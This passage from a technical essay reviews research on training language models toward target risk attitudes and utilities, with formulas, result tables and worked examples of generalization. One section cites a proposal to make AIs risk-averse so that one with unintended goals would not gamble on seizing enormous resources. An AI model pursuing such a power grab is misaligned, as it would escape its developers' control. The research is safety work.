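The preference switches at an α of about 0.0082. The agent's existing wealth doesn't affect this choice, because adding the same sum to every result multiplies M by the same factor for every option. A developer who rewards CARA choices therefore doesn't need to know how much money the agent thinks it has.

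### New lotteries, more options and other areas of life

Wang, Li and Chen (2025), in *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, trained six open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters toward six target formulas. Two were CARA with different values of α. Three used constant relative risk aversion (CRRA), which treats risks as proportions of the amounts involved, and one of these was risk-seeking. The sixth came from prospect theory, a description of human choice in which losses weigh more than gains.

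A typical question offered a choice between a gamble with a 50% chance each of $100 and $200 and one with a 60% chance of $120 and a 40% chance of $140. The researchers drew these numbers at random. They also picked each training answer at random, with probabilities from the Bradley–Terry model, using each option's expected utility times a constant as its score. Some training answers are therefore "wrong" in that they favor the option with lower expected utility, much as a small panel of voters produces some wrong answers. But here the researchers know the formula, so they can compute the best score a model could achieve.

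Fine-tuning made the models more accurate, but putting up to 40 of the target's choices in the prompt did not. The table shows averages over all 36 combinations of model and formula.

| Test | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| New lotteries with two options | 82.7% | 91.0% | 97.2% |
| Lotteries with four options | – | 80.4% | 92.4% |

In the two-option test, only the numbers were new. A high score there requires little more than interpolating between dollar amounts, which a simple curve can do. The four-option test also changed the format, and the gap between DPO and the best possible score grew from 6 points to 12. Some of the models may have learned to compare two options without learning to value each one. But language models in general are also sensitive to extra options. Buchanan and Foster found that adding a third, clearly worse portfolio shifted the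 odds that models without special training gave to the other two.

The accuracy figures would be easier to interpret next to a simple baseline. An untrained model that always picked the option with the highest average payout would agree with a mildly risk-averse formula on many questions without having learned anything about risk.

Wang and colleagues also gave models trained toward CRRA formulas DOSPERT, a psychological questionnaire about how likely someone is to take various risks, and how dangerous those risks seem, in finance, health and safety, recreation, ethics and social life. The model trained to be risk-seeking reported the most willingness to take financial risks and consistently rated risks as less threatening than the other models did. The models' willingness to take risks differed most in finance and fairly little in the other four areas.

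The questionnaire format was equally new in all five areas, so the weaker effect outside finance probably comes from the change of subject. However, the formula gives no right answers outside finance, because a utility function for dollars doesn't determine whether to go skydiving or disagree with one's boss. The questionnaire therefore measures how far the effects of training spread, not how often the model agrees with its target, and it gives no transfer ratio.

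### Two preset levels of risk tolerance

Buchanan and Foster used a different formula for choices between investment portfolios. Each portfolio has an expected return μ and a standard deviation σ, both in percent, and its utility is

V = μ − β(σ² + μ²)

where a higher β means more aversion to risk. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model from the assembly experiment, toward β = 0.0001, which is almost risk-neutral, and separately toward β = 0.0045.

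For example, one portfolio might return 6% with a standard deviation of 15%, and another 10% with a standard deviation of 35%. At β = 0.0001 their utilities are 5.97 and 9.87, so the model should pick the riskier one. At β = 0.0045 they are 4.83 and 4.04, so it should pick the safer one. Before training, the model's own β was about 0.009, so training toward either target meant making it less risk averse. Even the study's "more risk averse" target was only about half the model's starting β.

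For each training question, the researchers computed the utility gap between the portfolios and converted it into the odds the model should give "A" over "B". The model thus learned how strong each preference should be as well as which option to prefer. Buchanan and Foster report that its choices matched both targets with high precision.

The study builds its menus from a grid of 170 portfolios, with returns from 2% to 18% and standard deviations from 10% to 55%. The result can show only that the model applies a preset β to new combinations of familiar numbers. Far outside that range, the formula still ranks every option, but the developer may not want the model to follow the ranking. With β = 0.0045 and σ held fixed, any increase in the return beyond 111% lowers the utility, so maximizing utility would mean rejecting a higher return at the same risk.

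### From $100 to astronomical stakes

Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* proposes training AIs to be risk-averse as a safeguard in case they end up with goals their developers didn't intend. A risk-neutral AI might gamble on seizing enormous resources, whereas a sufficiently risk-averse one would accept a modest, reliable payment to cooperate. The essay recommends constant absolute risk aversion (CARA) as the target.

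Developers can afford to train only on small gambles, but the safeguard has to hold for huge ones. Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, built a benchmark to test whether it does, with α = 0.01 per dollar. Training uses prizes of up to $100, and the test stakes are up to 98 orders of magnitude larger. Before this training, Qwen3-8B chose the safe option about 2% of the time at astronomical stakes. Supervised fine-tuning raised this to around 70%, DPO to 52%, and activation steering, which changes the model's hidden states while it runs, to 39%.

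Much of the effect can therefore survive an enormous change in the numbers. But training on small gambles doesn't determine which formula a model extends to larger ones. A second agent might have $100 in savings and a utility equal to the logarithm of its total wealth. It would value the coin flip for $100 at $41, close to the CARA agent's $38, and the two would agree on most small gambles. If the prize were $1 million, the logarithmic agent would value the coin flip at about $9,900. The CARA agent would value it at $69, and no larger prize would raise that figure, because its utility can never rise above zero. Given a choice between this coin flip and a guaranteed $1,000, the logarithmic agent would gamble and the CARA agent would take the $1,000. So a model could learn the CARA agent's choices on small gambles correctly and still take the million-dollar gamble.

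The demonstrations for supervised fine-tuning reduce this ambiguity because they spell out the CARA arithmetic in words. A model trained on them can learn the written procedure and apply it to larger numbers. This is generalization, but an assembly's votes come with no such procedure to learn.

At high stakes, a model could also answer correctly by always picking the option with the smaller chance of the worst result, a much simpler rule that doesn't use α. One test question offers a choice between a 14% chance of losing $70,000 with an 86% chance of winning $28,000, and a 22% chance of losing $70,000 with a 78% chance of winning $890,000. At α = 0.01, the possible loss dominates the expected utility, so the CARA agent takes the option with the 14% chance of losing.

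### Training a cautious character

Dhoot and colleagues tried to teach the same attitude without showing the model any questions of this type. They wrote "constitutions" of 8 to 13 first-person statements, such as "I am risk-averse, not timid", along with the CARA formula and the value of α. The model being trained answered 960 open-ended prompts without seeing the constitution. One prompt was about whether to leave a stable job for a less secure one with a 20% raise. A frozen copy of the model, with the constitution in its prompt, computed the probability it would have given each word of those answers. Training moved the model's probabilities toward the copy's.

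The researchers compared this with three methods from Zhang and colleagues: supervised fine-tuning on 1,000 worked answers, DPO on 600 pairs of answers, and "tie training", which replaces 300 of the 1,000 worked answers with questions where the best options are exactly tied. The baselines were trained on the benchmark's own menus, but not with high stakes. The character-trained models had no training on the menu format, but their prompts included some high-stakes decisions, such as how to spend a $1 billion research budget.

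The table gives the share of answers that match the CARA formula. "Menus" averages over medium, high and astronomical stakes. "New formats" averages over four tests that no model trained on: a choice buried in a longer document, a choice made by calling a software tool, probabilities given in words, and a budget to split instead of options to pick from.

| Model | Test | Untrained | Character | Supervised | Tie training | DPO |
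|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | Menus | 44% | 54% | 69% | 52% | 47% |
| | New formats | 55% | 89% | 55% | 57% | 52% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Menus | 19% | 39% | 19% | 16% | 43% |
| | New formats | 28% | 95% | 46% | 50% | 49% |
| Gemma-4-12B | Menus | 10% | 86% | 66% | 59% | 11% |
| | New formats | 47% | 77% | 85% | 83% | 46% |
| Gemma-4-31B | Menus | 14% | 91% | 47% | 89% | 13% |
| | New formats | 53% | 75% | 63% | 83% | 51% |

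Character training did best in new formats on both Qwen models, while supervised fine-tuning or tie training did best on the Gemma models. The comparison somewhat favors character training, because its results come from the best of twelve constitutions, picked by menu score, while each baseline had only one run. On Gemma-4-31B, the twelve constitutions scored between 45% and 91% on the menus and averaged about 69%, well below tie training's score.

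A control suggests that the content of the constitution matters. The researchers used the same training to give a model the character of someone who looks after a small-town mineral collection, with no mention of risk. On Gemma-4-12B, this raised the menu score only from 10% to 22%, compared with 86% for the best cautious character.

Qwen3.8-27B scored 39% on the menus but 95% in the new formats, which should be no easier. The instructions may explain part of the gap. On the menus, every model was instructed to think briefly and return only a label. The new formats had no such instruction, so the model was free to do the arithmetic its constitution requires. When splitting a budget, it typically wrote about 2,450 tokens (words or word fragments), and 86% of its answers were closer to the CARA split than to a risk-neutral or an overly cautious one.

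Gemma-4-31B typically answered the same questions in two tokens and put nothing into the gamble every time. It also failed a fifth test of favorable gambles that an agent with α = 0.01 should accept and one with α = 0.1 should refuse. The untrained model accepted all of them, and the character-trained model refused all of them. Its menu scores are consistent with this caution, rising from 86% at medium stakes to 97% at astronomical ones, where extreme caution is almost always right. On a separate set of menus designed to catch too much caution, its score fell from 82% to 62%. Much of what this model learned seems to be "avoid risk", which can't be distinguished from the target attitude using the high-stakes menus. Tie training scored 98.5% on the menus designed to catch too much caution, so it taught this model a better-calibrated attitude within the familiar format.

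Dhoot and colleagues also varied what was at stake. Under its best constitution, Gemma-4-31B matched the CARA formula on 81% of questions about computing time, up from 23%. Its score stayed at 15% on questions about saving lives and rose only from 21% to 26% on questions about a user's money. Under that constitution, the model should be cautious only with its own resources and should follow the user's preferences with the user's money, so the last two results should not be counted as failed transfer. Tie training raised the score on users' money to 81%. A developer who wanted the AI to be cautious only with its own resources would count that increase as a fault.

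Some choices unrelated to gambles also changed. Qwen3.8-27B chose a smaller reward soon over a larger one later 33% of the time before training and 72% afterwards, averaged over the twelve constitutions. Training on the mineral-collection character raised the rate to 53%, so about half of this change may come from the training procedure itself.

### How far risk attitudes agree without special training

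There would be more reason to expect transfer from one kind of risky choice to another if models' risk attitudes in the two were already correlated. Fish, Sosa and Murthy (2026), in *Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs*, measured the risk attitudes of 54 models from six companies with eight evaluations. Two were surveys, including DOSPERT. Two used lotteries, such as a 50% chance of $1,000 against various guaranteed sums. The other four used dilemmas written by people, such as whether to leave a career to retrain. In two of these, the model wrote advice, and another model judged which of two pieces of advice was riskier. In the other two, the model rated advice written by others.

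Survey scores predicted how risky a model's advice was, but lottery scores did not. Fish and colleagues similarly found, in experiments with 547 people, that surveys predicted which advice people preferred and lotteries didn't. The surveys that predicted people's preferences were even more informative about models.

Training on lotteries might therefore do little to change a model's advice about careers or health, even if the model agrees with its target on every new lottery. This would be consistent with the small changes outside finance in Wang and colleagues' questionnaire. Character training looks more promising in this respect. Gemma-4-31B endorsed 51% of risk-averse personality statements before training, more than 90% after character training with any of the constitutions, and between 52% and 60% with the three baselines. But we can't infer the effects of training from correlations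 between existing models. Training one attitude might also change another that varies independently of it across the 54 models, or might separate two that usually go together.

Even within lotteries, a model's risk attitude can depend on the size of the stakes. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) measured the risk premium, the share of a gamble's average payout that a model would give up for certainty. Between $10 and $10 million, the premiums of Qwen3 8B and Llama 4 Maverick stayed within 4% of zero, while those of Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash rose from about 5% to roughly 15%. A developer therefore can't assume a model will treat large sums the way it treats small ones. A CARA agent with α = 0.01 has a premium of 24% on the coin flip for $100 and more than 99.9% on a coin flip for $1 million. The benchmark's target is therefore far from any of these models' ordinary behavior,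 which makes the gains at high stakes more impressive.

### One parameter and hundreds of outcomes

These experiments are unusually favorable to transfer. Once a model has the CARA formula, a single number, α, determines every choice between gambles over money. If α is between 0 and 0.1 and the target answers without noise, each well-chosen question can halve the remaining range, so ten questions narrow it to a width of about 0.0001. There is no comparable shortcut for learning an assembly's views on 373 outcomes as different as a kayak and a national carbon tax, unless those views have some simpler structure.

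The text of a gamble also contains everything the formula needs. "A 50% chance of $100" gives the amount and its probability, so a model only has to combine them. But no quantity in "Insulin becomes free" determines how much an assembly values that outcome, so to rank it correctly without having trained on it, the model must work out what the citizens care about and how much free insulin would contribute to that.

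Success with gambles is therefore weak evidence that training on assembly votes would generalize to new outcomes. The failures are more informative. Gemma-4-31B's constitution included a one-parameter rule and the parameter's value, but the model still learned a cruder rule that gave the same answers as the intended one on most of the high-stakes questions.

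## How many dimensions fitted utilities have

With a risk formula, a few questions can settle every other choice, because a single number determines them all. Preferences over kayaks and carbon taxes would have the same advantage if they depended on only a few features of the outcomes. As a formula, this hypothesis is

u(o) = a · z(o) = a₁z₁(o) + a₂z₂(o) + … + a_d z_d(o)

where z(o) lists d features of the outcome o, such as its cost or how left- or right-wing it is, and a lists the weight on each feature. The features stay the same whoever is choosing, and only the weights differ. If d is small, a few pairs can fix the weights and therefore every other choice.

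For example, six policies can be described by one feature, their place on a left–right scale. The model starts with a weight of −0.35 on this feature, so it favors left-wing policies. The target weight is +0.35.

| Policy | z | Utility before | Utility after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public health insurance plan | −3 | 1.05 | −1.05 |
| National carbon tax | −2 | 0.70 | −0.70 |
| Heat pump subsidy | −1 | 0.35 | −0.35 |
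| School vouchers | 1 | −0.35 | 0.35 |
| Corporate tax cut | 2 | −0.70 | 0.70 |
| Abolition of the estate tax | 3 | −1.05 | 1.05 |

Training covers two pairs of policies. The target is to pick the corporate tax cut over the carbon tax 80% of the time, and vouchers over the heat pump subsidy 67% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, these shares imply utility gaps of 1.39 and 0.69. The policies in the two pairs are 4 and 2 steps apart on the scale, so both gaps give a weight of 0.35. Once the model has that weight, its other 13 choices reverse too. For example, it now picks abolishing the estate tax over the insurance plan 89% of the time, up from 11%, though neither policy appeared in training.

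With more features, each vote share gives one equation for the weights, and the policies in the pairs have to differ in the right ways. For example, if both policies in each training pair cost the same, the votes contain no information about the weight on cost. The model could also match the votes without changing any general weight, by changing the utilities of the four training policies and leaving the other two unchanged.

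The hypothesis is trivially true if the features can be anything, because any list of utilities has one dimension if we define the feature as the utility itself and set its weight to 1. The hypothesis is testable only if the features come from another source, such as the text of the outcomes or the way other people and models rank them.

### How many comparisons a ranking takes

There are n! ways to rank n items, and one comparison can at best halve the number of rankings still possible. Finding an arbitrary ranking therefore takes at least log₂(n!) comparisons, which grows like n log n. For the 373 outcomes in Mazeika and colleagues' assembly experiment, the minimum is about 2,650 comparisons.

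Far fewer rankings are possible if the items have known positions in a space with d dimensions. *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons* (Jamieson and Nowak, 2011) studies rankings by distance from an unknown ideal point, which include rankings by linear utility as a special case. For n items, the number of possible rankings grows like n²ᵈ, so the minimum number of comparisons grows like d log n. By the paper's formula, 373 outcomes need at least 32 comparisons in two dimensions and 139 in ten.

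Their algorithm comes within a constant factor of this minimum on average. It adds items one at a time and requests a comparison only if the positions and earlier answers don't already determine the result. Soon they determine most results. Once the algorithm has ranked k items, the chance that a given comparison with the next item is still undetermined is on the order of 1/k².

The saving depends on several assumptions:

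- The algorithm knows every item's position in advance.
- Every answer agrees with a single ranking. Jamieson and Nowak also give a version that tolerates some wrong answers, but it needs on the order of d log² n comparisons and finds a ranking that is only probably and approximately right.
- Each question depends on the earlier answers.
- The figure is an average over possible rankings. Even in two dimensions, some arrangements of the items can require n − 1 comparisons.

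The assembly experiment doesn't meet these conditions, because its votes are noisy and the model didn't have the outcomes' positions. The choice of pairs also matters a great deal. By Jamieson and Nowak's formula, if the researchers drew 5,098 training pairs at random and the outcomes lay in two known dimensions, even perfect answers would have at most a 0.5% chance of determining the exact ranking.

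A developer doesn't need an exact ranking, though, because most of the uncertainty concerns near ties. In *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries*, Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik (2024) distinguish predicting unseen choices from recovering the weights. If the features are known and the answers contain no noise, random pairs are enough to predict most unseen choices, and the number needed grows in proportion to the number of features. But for many distributions of pairs, no reasonable number of random pairs is enough to recover the weights. A developer who chooses the pairs can recover them efficiently, even from noisy answers.

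Noise also weakens the guarantee for prediction. With Bradley–Terry or Thurstone noise, it no longer holds for every distribution of pairs, because all the pairs could be near ties with answers close to coin flips. Ge and colleagues restore it under extra conditions on how the pairs are spread out and how often the answers are close to random.

The guarantee for prediction covers test pairs drawn in the same way as the training pairs, as in a random split, but not pairs from a withheld category. If cost hardly varies among the training outcomes, a wrong weight on cost causes few errors there but could cause many on health policies with very different costs. A model could therefore predict randomly held-out pairs well without having learned the weights it needs for a new category.

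### Principal components and the policy map

Principal component analysis compares many sets of utilities over the same outcomes to find shared features. It subtracts each outcome's average utility across the sets, then finds the first component, which is the weighted sum of utilities that varies most between sets. Each later component is the weighted sum that captures the most remaining variation while staying at right angles to the earlier components.

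Suppose four politicians' utilities for a carbon tax and a corporate tax cut, after subtracting the averages, are (2, −1), (1, −2), (−1, 2) and (−2, 1). Each policy has a variance of 2.5, for a total of 5. The first component is the carbon tax utility minus the tax cut utility, divided by √2. It is about 2.12 for the first two politicians and −2.12 for the other two, so its variance is 4.5, or 90% of the total. This component separates the two camps, and the remaining 10% is variation within each camp.

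Mazeika and colleagues' policy map plots language models and more than 30 simulated politicians and party averages on the first two components. The first component, the left–right direction, accounts for 74.0% of the variance, the second for 8.8%, and all the others together for 17.2%.

These figures describe how the models and politicians differ from one another. Subtracting the averages removes whatever they all agree on, so the models' utilities could depend on hundreds of features and still produce the same map if they differed mainly in how far left they lean. The map also covers only policies, many of which divide the parties. A list that included kayaks, asteroid strikes and lives saved might give a very different result.

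A third difficulty is that Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct played every politician, and the opinions of people simulated by a language model tend to be too one-dimensional. Bang, Kim and Min (2026), in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, had three newer models answer survey questions using the demographic details, party and ideology of real respondents. The simulated respondents' opinions on unrelated issues were 1.6 to 4.6 times as correlated as real people's, and party explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variance. The strongest model, OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol, exaggerated the most. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) reports that political views explain about 10% of the variation in real people's attitudes to gender roles, but 60% to 69% among simulated respondents.

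Real opinions have some common structure too. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) reports that people's positions on different issues all correlate positively once coded as liberal or conservative, but many issues don't align closely with the main axis. Politicians may be closer to a single axis than the public is, since Bang and colleagues cite research showing that consistent ideology is found mostly among people who follow politics closely. The 74% could therefore be roughly right for real politicians but a poor guide to ordinary citizens.

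The citizens in the simulated assembly probably have the same fault, since each profile includes a party, and this may make their votes easier to generalize from than real votes. But the panels mix both parties, so much of the effect of party cancels out when their votes are averaged. The target therefore has a small left–right weight, and its ranking of policies from the same side depends on the other features the voters respond to.

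Simulated voters are hard to make more varied without making them less consistent. Bang and colleagues found that a higher sampling temperature, instructions to be diverse and longer backstories reduced the correlations between issues mainly by making each person's answers more random. With Qwen3.8-27B, these simulated people were only 33% to 59% as consistent as real people who answered the same questions twice, ten days apart. Giving each simulated person fixed departures from the party line worked better. On one survey, it lowered the correlation between unrelated issues to 1.10 times the human level, and the simulated people were 95% as consistent as real people.

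### The target, the model and the change

"Utilities are low-dimensional" can be a claim about the target's preferences, the model's own utilities, or the change training makes to the model's utilities. Any one of these claims can be true without the others, though people often confuse them.

Suppose the target ranks everything as the model does, except that it places right-wing policies higher. However complicated the two rankings are, only one number needs to change, the weight on the left–right feature. Conversely, a target could rank policies purely from left to right while the model learns the utilities of 298 outcomes one by one. The target would then have one dimension, but the change would have hundreds and would not affect the outcomes left out of training.

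The number of dimensions in the target utility depends on what the developer chooses. A CARA target has one parameter. Nobody has published a comparable analysis of the assembly votes.

*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) offers some evidence from politics about the model's own utilities. It codes a model's answers to 46 survey questions as +1 for conservative and −1 for liberal and computes their variance. The average variance is 0.60, close to the 0.61 for people who identify as strong Democrats or strong Republicans. At a variance of 0.60, about 82% of the answers fall on one side. One left–right feature would therefore predict most of the answers but miss eight or nine of the 46. The coding also doesn't capture how a model ranks two liberal policies against each other.

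The change from training matters most for generalization, and Graham and colleagues' experiments provide the most direct evidence about it. Training GPT-4.1 on workplace advice with a focus on diversity shifted its answers on other subjects 90% as much as training on left-leaning economics did, and the pattern across subjects looked nearly the same. Two such different datasets probably produce the same pattern because they move the model along a shared direction. Other datasets didn't fit this direction. For example, training on a snobbish taste for classical music moved answers on most subjects to the right but answers on the environment to the left.

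*Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* reports a counterexample. A model trained to favor coastal teams and one trained to favor Southern teams gave similar political answers, and both supported gun rights and abortion more than before fine-tuning. A single left–right weight can't produce that combination, but part of it may be incoherence, since both models also struggled to explain their answers.

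The dimensions of the change in utilities are also separate from those of the change in the model's parameters. *Preference Tuning as Spectral Update Reorganization* (2026) reports that the parameter change has a few dominant directions and many smaller ones.

### Testing the change directly

A researcher can compare fitted utilities before and after training and check whether a few components predict how the held-out outcomes moved. One training run isn't enough, because a single list of changes always lies along a single line. A workable test could use 20 runs:

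1. Choose 20 targets, such as assemblies drawn from different regions or age groups, and withhold the same 75 of the 373 outcomes from all the training sets.
2. Train a fresh copy of the model toward each target. Fit utilities to all 373 outcomes before and after training, and subtract the old from the new.
3. Run a principal component analysis on the changes in 19 of the copies.
4. For the remaining copy, use the changes on its 298 training outcomes to estimate how far it moved along each leading component. Then predict its changes on the 75 held-out outcomes.
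5. Repeat until every copy has been left out once.

If Δ(o) is the actual change for outcome o and Δ̂(o) the predicted one, the share captured is

1 − Σ (Δ(o) − Δ̂(o))² / Σ Δ(o)²

summed over the held-out outcomes. If the squared changes add up to 40 and the squared prediction errors to 12, the components capture 70%.

The zero point of fitted utilities is arbitrary, so the researcher needs to give each set the same average before subtracting. Training may also just make the model less decisive, which shrinks all the gaps between utilities without changing their ranking. A single number describes that change very well, so the researcher should estimate the shrinkage separately and remove it. Fitting the untrained model twice, with fresh answers each time, would show how much of the apparent change is measurement error.

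A high share captured would show that outcomes move together, but the held-out outcomes could still follow the leading component away from the target, so the share needs to be reported with agreement scores. Mazeika and colleagues' map can't replace this test because it doesn't show any movement of the trained model outside the map's two components.

### Several orderings in one model

So far each model has had a single list of utilities. Chawla and colleagues argue that one list is often not enough. They asked seven open-weight models to compare every pair of 50 items in each of four tasks. The tasks were choosing the funnier joke, choosing whom a runaway car should sacrifice (dilemmas from the Moral Machine study), naming the larger of two US cities, and naming the isotope with the longer half-life. They varied the wording, the order of the options and the labels.

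Chawla and colleagues' test relies on a rule called strong stochastic transitivity. If a model picks $5,000 over a kayak 70% of the time and the kayak over $10 80% of the time, it should pick $5,000 over $10 at least 80% of the time. Any single ordering obeys this rule if the noise has the same distribution for every item. They measured how far win rates fell short of the rule, then simulated how large the shortfall would be if the answers came from one ordering plus random noise.

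The real shortfall was larger in nearly every case, even within a single wording and order of options. For example, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B would sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman. But it would also sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete. The size of the effect varied enormously: with wording and order fixed, the typical excess over chance was 9.2 percentage points for OLMo 3 7B on the moral dilemmas and 0.02 points for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations.

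The test doesn't rule out the version of Thurstone's model that Mazeika and colleagues use, which gives each outcome its own variance. Suppose the mean utilities are 1.1 for a horse, 1 for a kayak and 0 for $10, and the variances are 9 for the horse and 0.1 for the other two. The horse then beats the kayak 51% of the time and the kayak beats $10 99% of the time, but the horse beats $10 only 64% of the time. These rates break the rule badly even though the means put the outcomes in a single order. Full cycles like the one with the athlete would still count against the model, since in it the outcome with the higher mean always wins more often.

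A single ordering can also fail a statistical test and still predict well. The rankings Zhou and Ackerman fitted to other models predicted held-out choices well, and one model's ranking of people of different religions predicted every held-out choice correctly.

As an alternative, Chawla and colleagues fit a mixture of up to five orderings. For each answer, one ordering is drawn at random, with some more likely than others. The answer is then either a coin flip or a draw from the Bradley–Terry model with that ordering's scores. The table gives the effective number of orderings, which is higher when the probability is spread more evenly. For example, two orderings count as 2 if they are equally likely and as 1.4 if the split is 90–10.

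| Model | Moral dilemmas | Jokes | City populations | Half-lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 1.64* | 2.99 | 4.08 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 2.00 | 2.18 | 1.99 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 3.49* | 4.86 | 1.00 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* | 1.88 | 3.03 | 4.48 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 1.00 | 1.11 | 2.97* |

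The fitting procedure didn't converge properly for the figures marked with an asterisk. Figures near 5 are also doubtful, because 5 is the maximum and the method was less reliable there in tests on synthetic data. On pairs held out entirely from the fitting, the mixture predicted the answers at least as well as a single ordering in most cases, with the largest gains on the moral dilemmas and half-lives.

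An ordering in the mixture needn't represent a set of values. Cities have only one correct order by population, but OLMo 3 7B has almost five orderings for them. DeepSeek-R1 14B ranks Denver third in two of its orderings and 41st in its main one, which looks like inconsistent knowledge of Denver's population. The results are clearer for the moral dilemmas, where human answers split mainly into an ordering that favors children and pregnant women, with 59% of the weight, and one that favors doctors and executives, with 26%.

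The number of orderings is also different from the number of dimensions. A model that ranks policies from left to right 60% of the time and from right to left 40% of the time has two orderings and one dimension. A model that always combines ten features with the same weights has one ordering and ten dimensions. Chawla and colleagues mention comparison along several dimensions as another possible source of cycles but don't test it.

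A mixture could even make broad generalization easier. If a model already has two orderings of policies, training on a few pairs might only need to make one of them more likely, which would shift every choice on which the two disagree. But the mixture can't predict choices involving an outcome missing from the comparisons, and neither can any other baseline that ignores the outcomes' text.

### Predicting choices from the text

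A linear utility over text features can score new outcomes. In the earlier example with votes on a kayak, a horse and two sums of money, the text-blind baseline predicted that only 22% of citizens would prefer a furnished apartment in New York City to $5,000. Suppose we add one feature, the logarithm of an outcome's market price. The scores of $10 and $5,000 differed by 3.00. Their prices differ by a factor of 500, or 2.7 powers of ten, so the feature's weight is 1.11 per power of ten. If the apartment is worth $1 million, it scores 2.56 higher than $5,000, and the prediction rises to 93%.

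Most outcomes have no price, so the features have to come from a more general source. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, start with an embedding of 4,096 numbers for each option. Twenty choices can't determine 4,096 weights, so they have a language model write reasons for choosing each option in many pairs, condense the reasons into ten named dimensions and judge which options score higher on each. For moral dilemmas, the dimensions include privacy and social harmony, and for movies, emotional depth and suspense. A regression then finds the direction in the embedding that best matches each dimension, so the method can score a new option on all ten dimensions from its text alone.

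In experiments with about 150 people per topic, Wojtowicz and colleagues fitted ten weights to each person's choices and predicted a choice left out of the fitting. The named dimensions beat ten random directions by 8.1 percentage points on moral dilemmas and 6.8 on movies. They also beat the ten principal components of the embeddings on dilemmas and roughly matched them on movies, even though the named dimensions capture only about 15% of the variation among the texts. Evidently, the differences that account for most of the variation aren't the ones that matter most for choices.

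The comparison with random directions doesn't show that 20 choices reveal what is distinctive about a person, because most people may weigh features such as privacy in a similar way, and good features would help even if everyone had the same weights. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, compared individual weights with average ones on people's choices between chatbot answers. They learned a few shared directions and one set of average weights from 140 people, then adjusted the weights for each of 60 others using 5 to 50 of that person's choices. The adjusted weights never beat the average ones, and with five choices they did 1.2 points worse.

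The method does work when the data contain personal preferences. After Eldagla and colleagues planted artificial ones in one of their datasets, accuracy on held-out choices rose from 54% to 83%. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) is more optimistic and reports that a few dozen ranked pairs can adapt a similar model to a new user. The disagreement matters most for a developer who wants to match one person from a handful of answers. It matters less for an assembly, which supplies thousands of votes on a single target. The average weights in Eldagla and colleagues' study did carry over to people left out of the fitting, beating the original scoring model by 2.9 points.

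A fine-tuned model should therefore be compared with a linear predictor trained on the same votes. In the assembly experiment, the researcher would embed all 373 outcomes, fit the weights to votes on the 298 training outcomes, and score the predictor on pairs of the 75 held-out outcomes. The researcher should choose the number of features using only the training outcomes. For a fair comparison, the predictor should also get the untrained model's fitted utilities as an extra feature, because fine-tuning starts from that ranking, which already agrees with the assembly 73% of the time.

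If the fine-tuned model and the predictor both reached 82% on the held-out pairs, the gain would be real, but a weighted sum of text features would be enough to explain it. If the predictor reached 86% while the model stayed at 82%, the votes would contain information about new outcomes that fine-tuning had failed to use. If the model scored well above the predictor, it would have learned something these features don't capture, and we could look for it in the pairs on which the two disagree.

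## How training on one pair changes scores for outcomes it never mentions

A linear predictor can score new outcomes because every score uses the same weights. A language model also computes all its answers with one set of parameters, so training on one question can change its answers to others. An approximate formula gives how much one small training step changes the model's choice between two outcomes, neither of which appears in the training question.

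### One training step

Let s(x) be the model's score for outcome x. For a pair of outcomes x and y, the Bradley–Terry formula converts the margin s(x) − s(y) into P, the probability that the model picks x. The target probability of picking x is p, for example the share of six citizens who voted for x.

Gradient descent, the basic method for training neural networks, turns this into a change in the parameters.

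1. The soft-label loss is −p log P − (1 − p) log(1 − P). Its slope with respect to the margin is P − p, so if P is below p, a larger margin lowers the loss.
2. The gradient ∇s(x) is a list with one number for each parameter, giving the rate at which s(x) rises as that parameter increases. The gradient of the margin is ∇s(x) − ∇s(y).
3. The step changes the parameters by η(p − P)[∇s(x) − ∇s(y)], where η is the step size.
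4. The score of another outcome x′ changes by approximately the dot product of its own gradient and this change in the parameters. (A dot product multiplies the matching entries of two lists and adds up the results.)

Write k(a, b) for the dot product of ∇s(a) and ∇s(b). It measures how similar the two gradients are, and it is large when the same parameters push both scores in the same direction. The score of x′ then changes by η(p − P)[k(x′, x) − k(x′, y)]. Subtracting the same expression for y′ gives the change in the margin of the unseen pair:

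η(p − P) [k(x′, x) − k(x′, y) − k(y′, x) + k(y′, y)]

The factor p − P is the model's error on the training question. If the model already matches the vote, the error is zero and the step changes nothing. The four similarities determine how much of the correction reaches the new pair.

Suppose the training question compares a national carbon tax (x) with a corporate tax cut (y). All six citizens choose the carbon tax and the model is undecided, so p − P is 0.5. With a step size of 1, η(p − P) is also 0.5. The test question compares a heat pump subsidy (x′) with school vouchers (y′), and the model is undecided on this question too. The table gives made-up similarities.

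| | Carbon tax | Corporate tax cut |
|---|---|---|
| Heat pump subsidy | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| School vouchers | 0.1 | 0.6 |

- The subsidy's score changes by 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.1) = 0.35. It rises mainly because it resembles the carbon tax, whose score the step raises.
- The vouchers' score changes by 0.5 × (0.1 − 0.6) = −0.25. It falls because vouchers resemble the tax cut.
- The margin therefore rises by 0.6, and the model now picks the subsidy 65% of the time instead of 50%.

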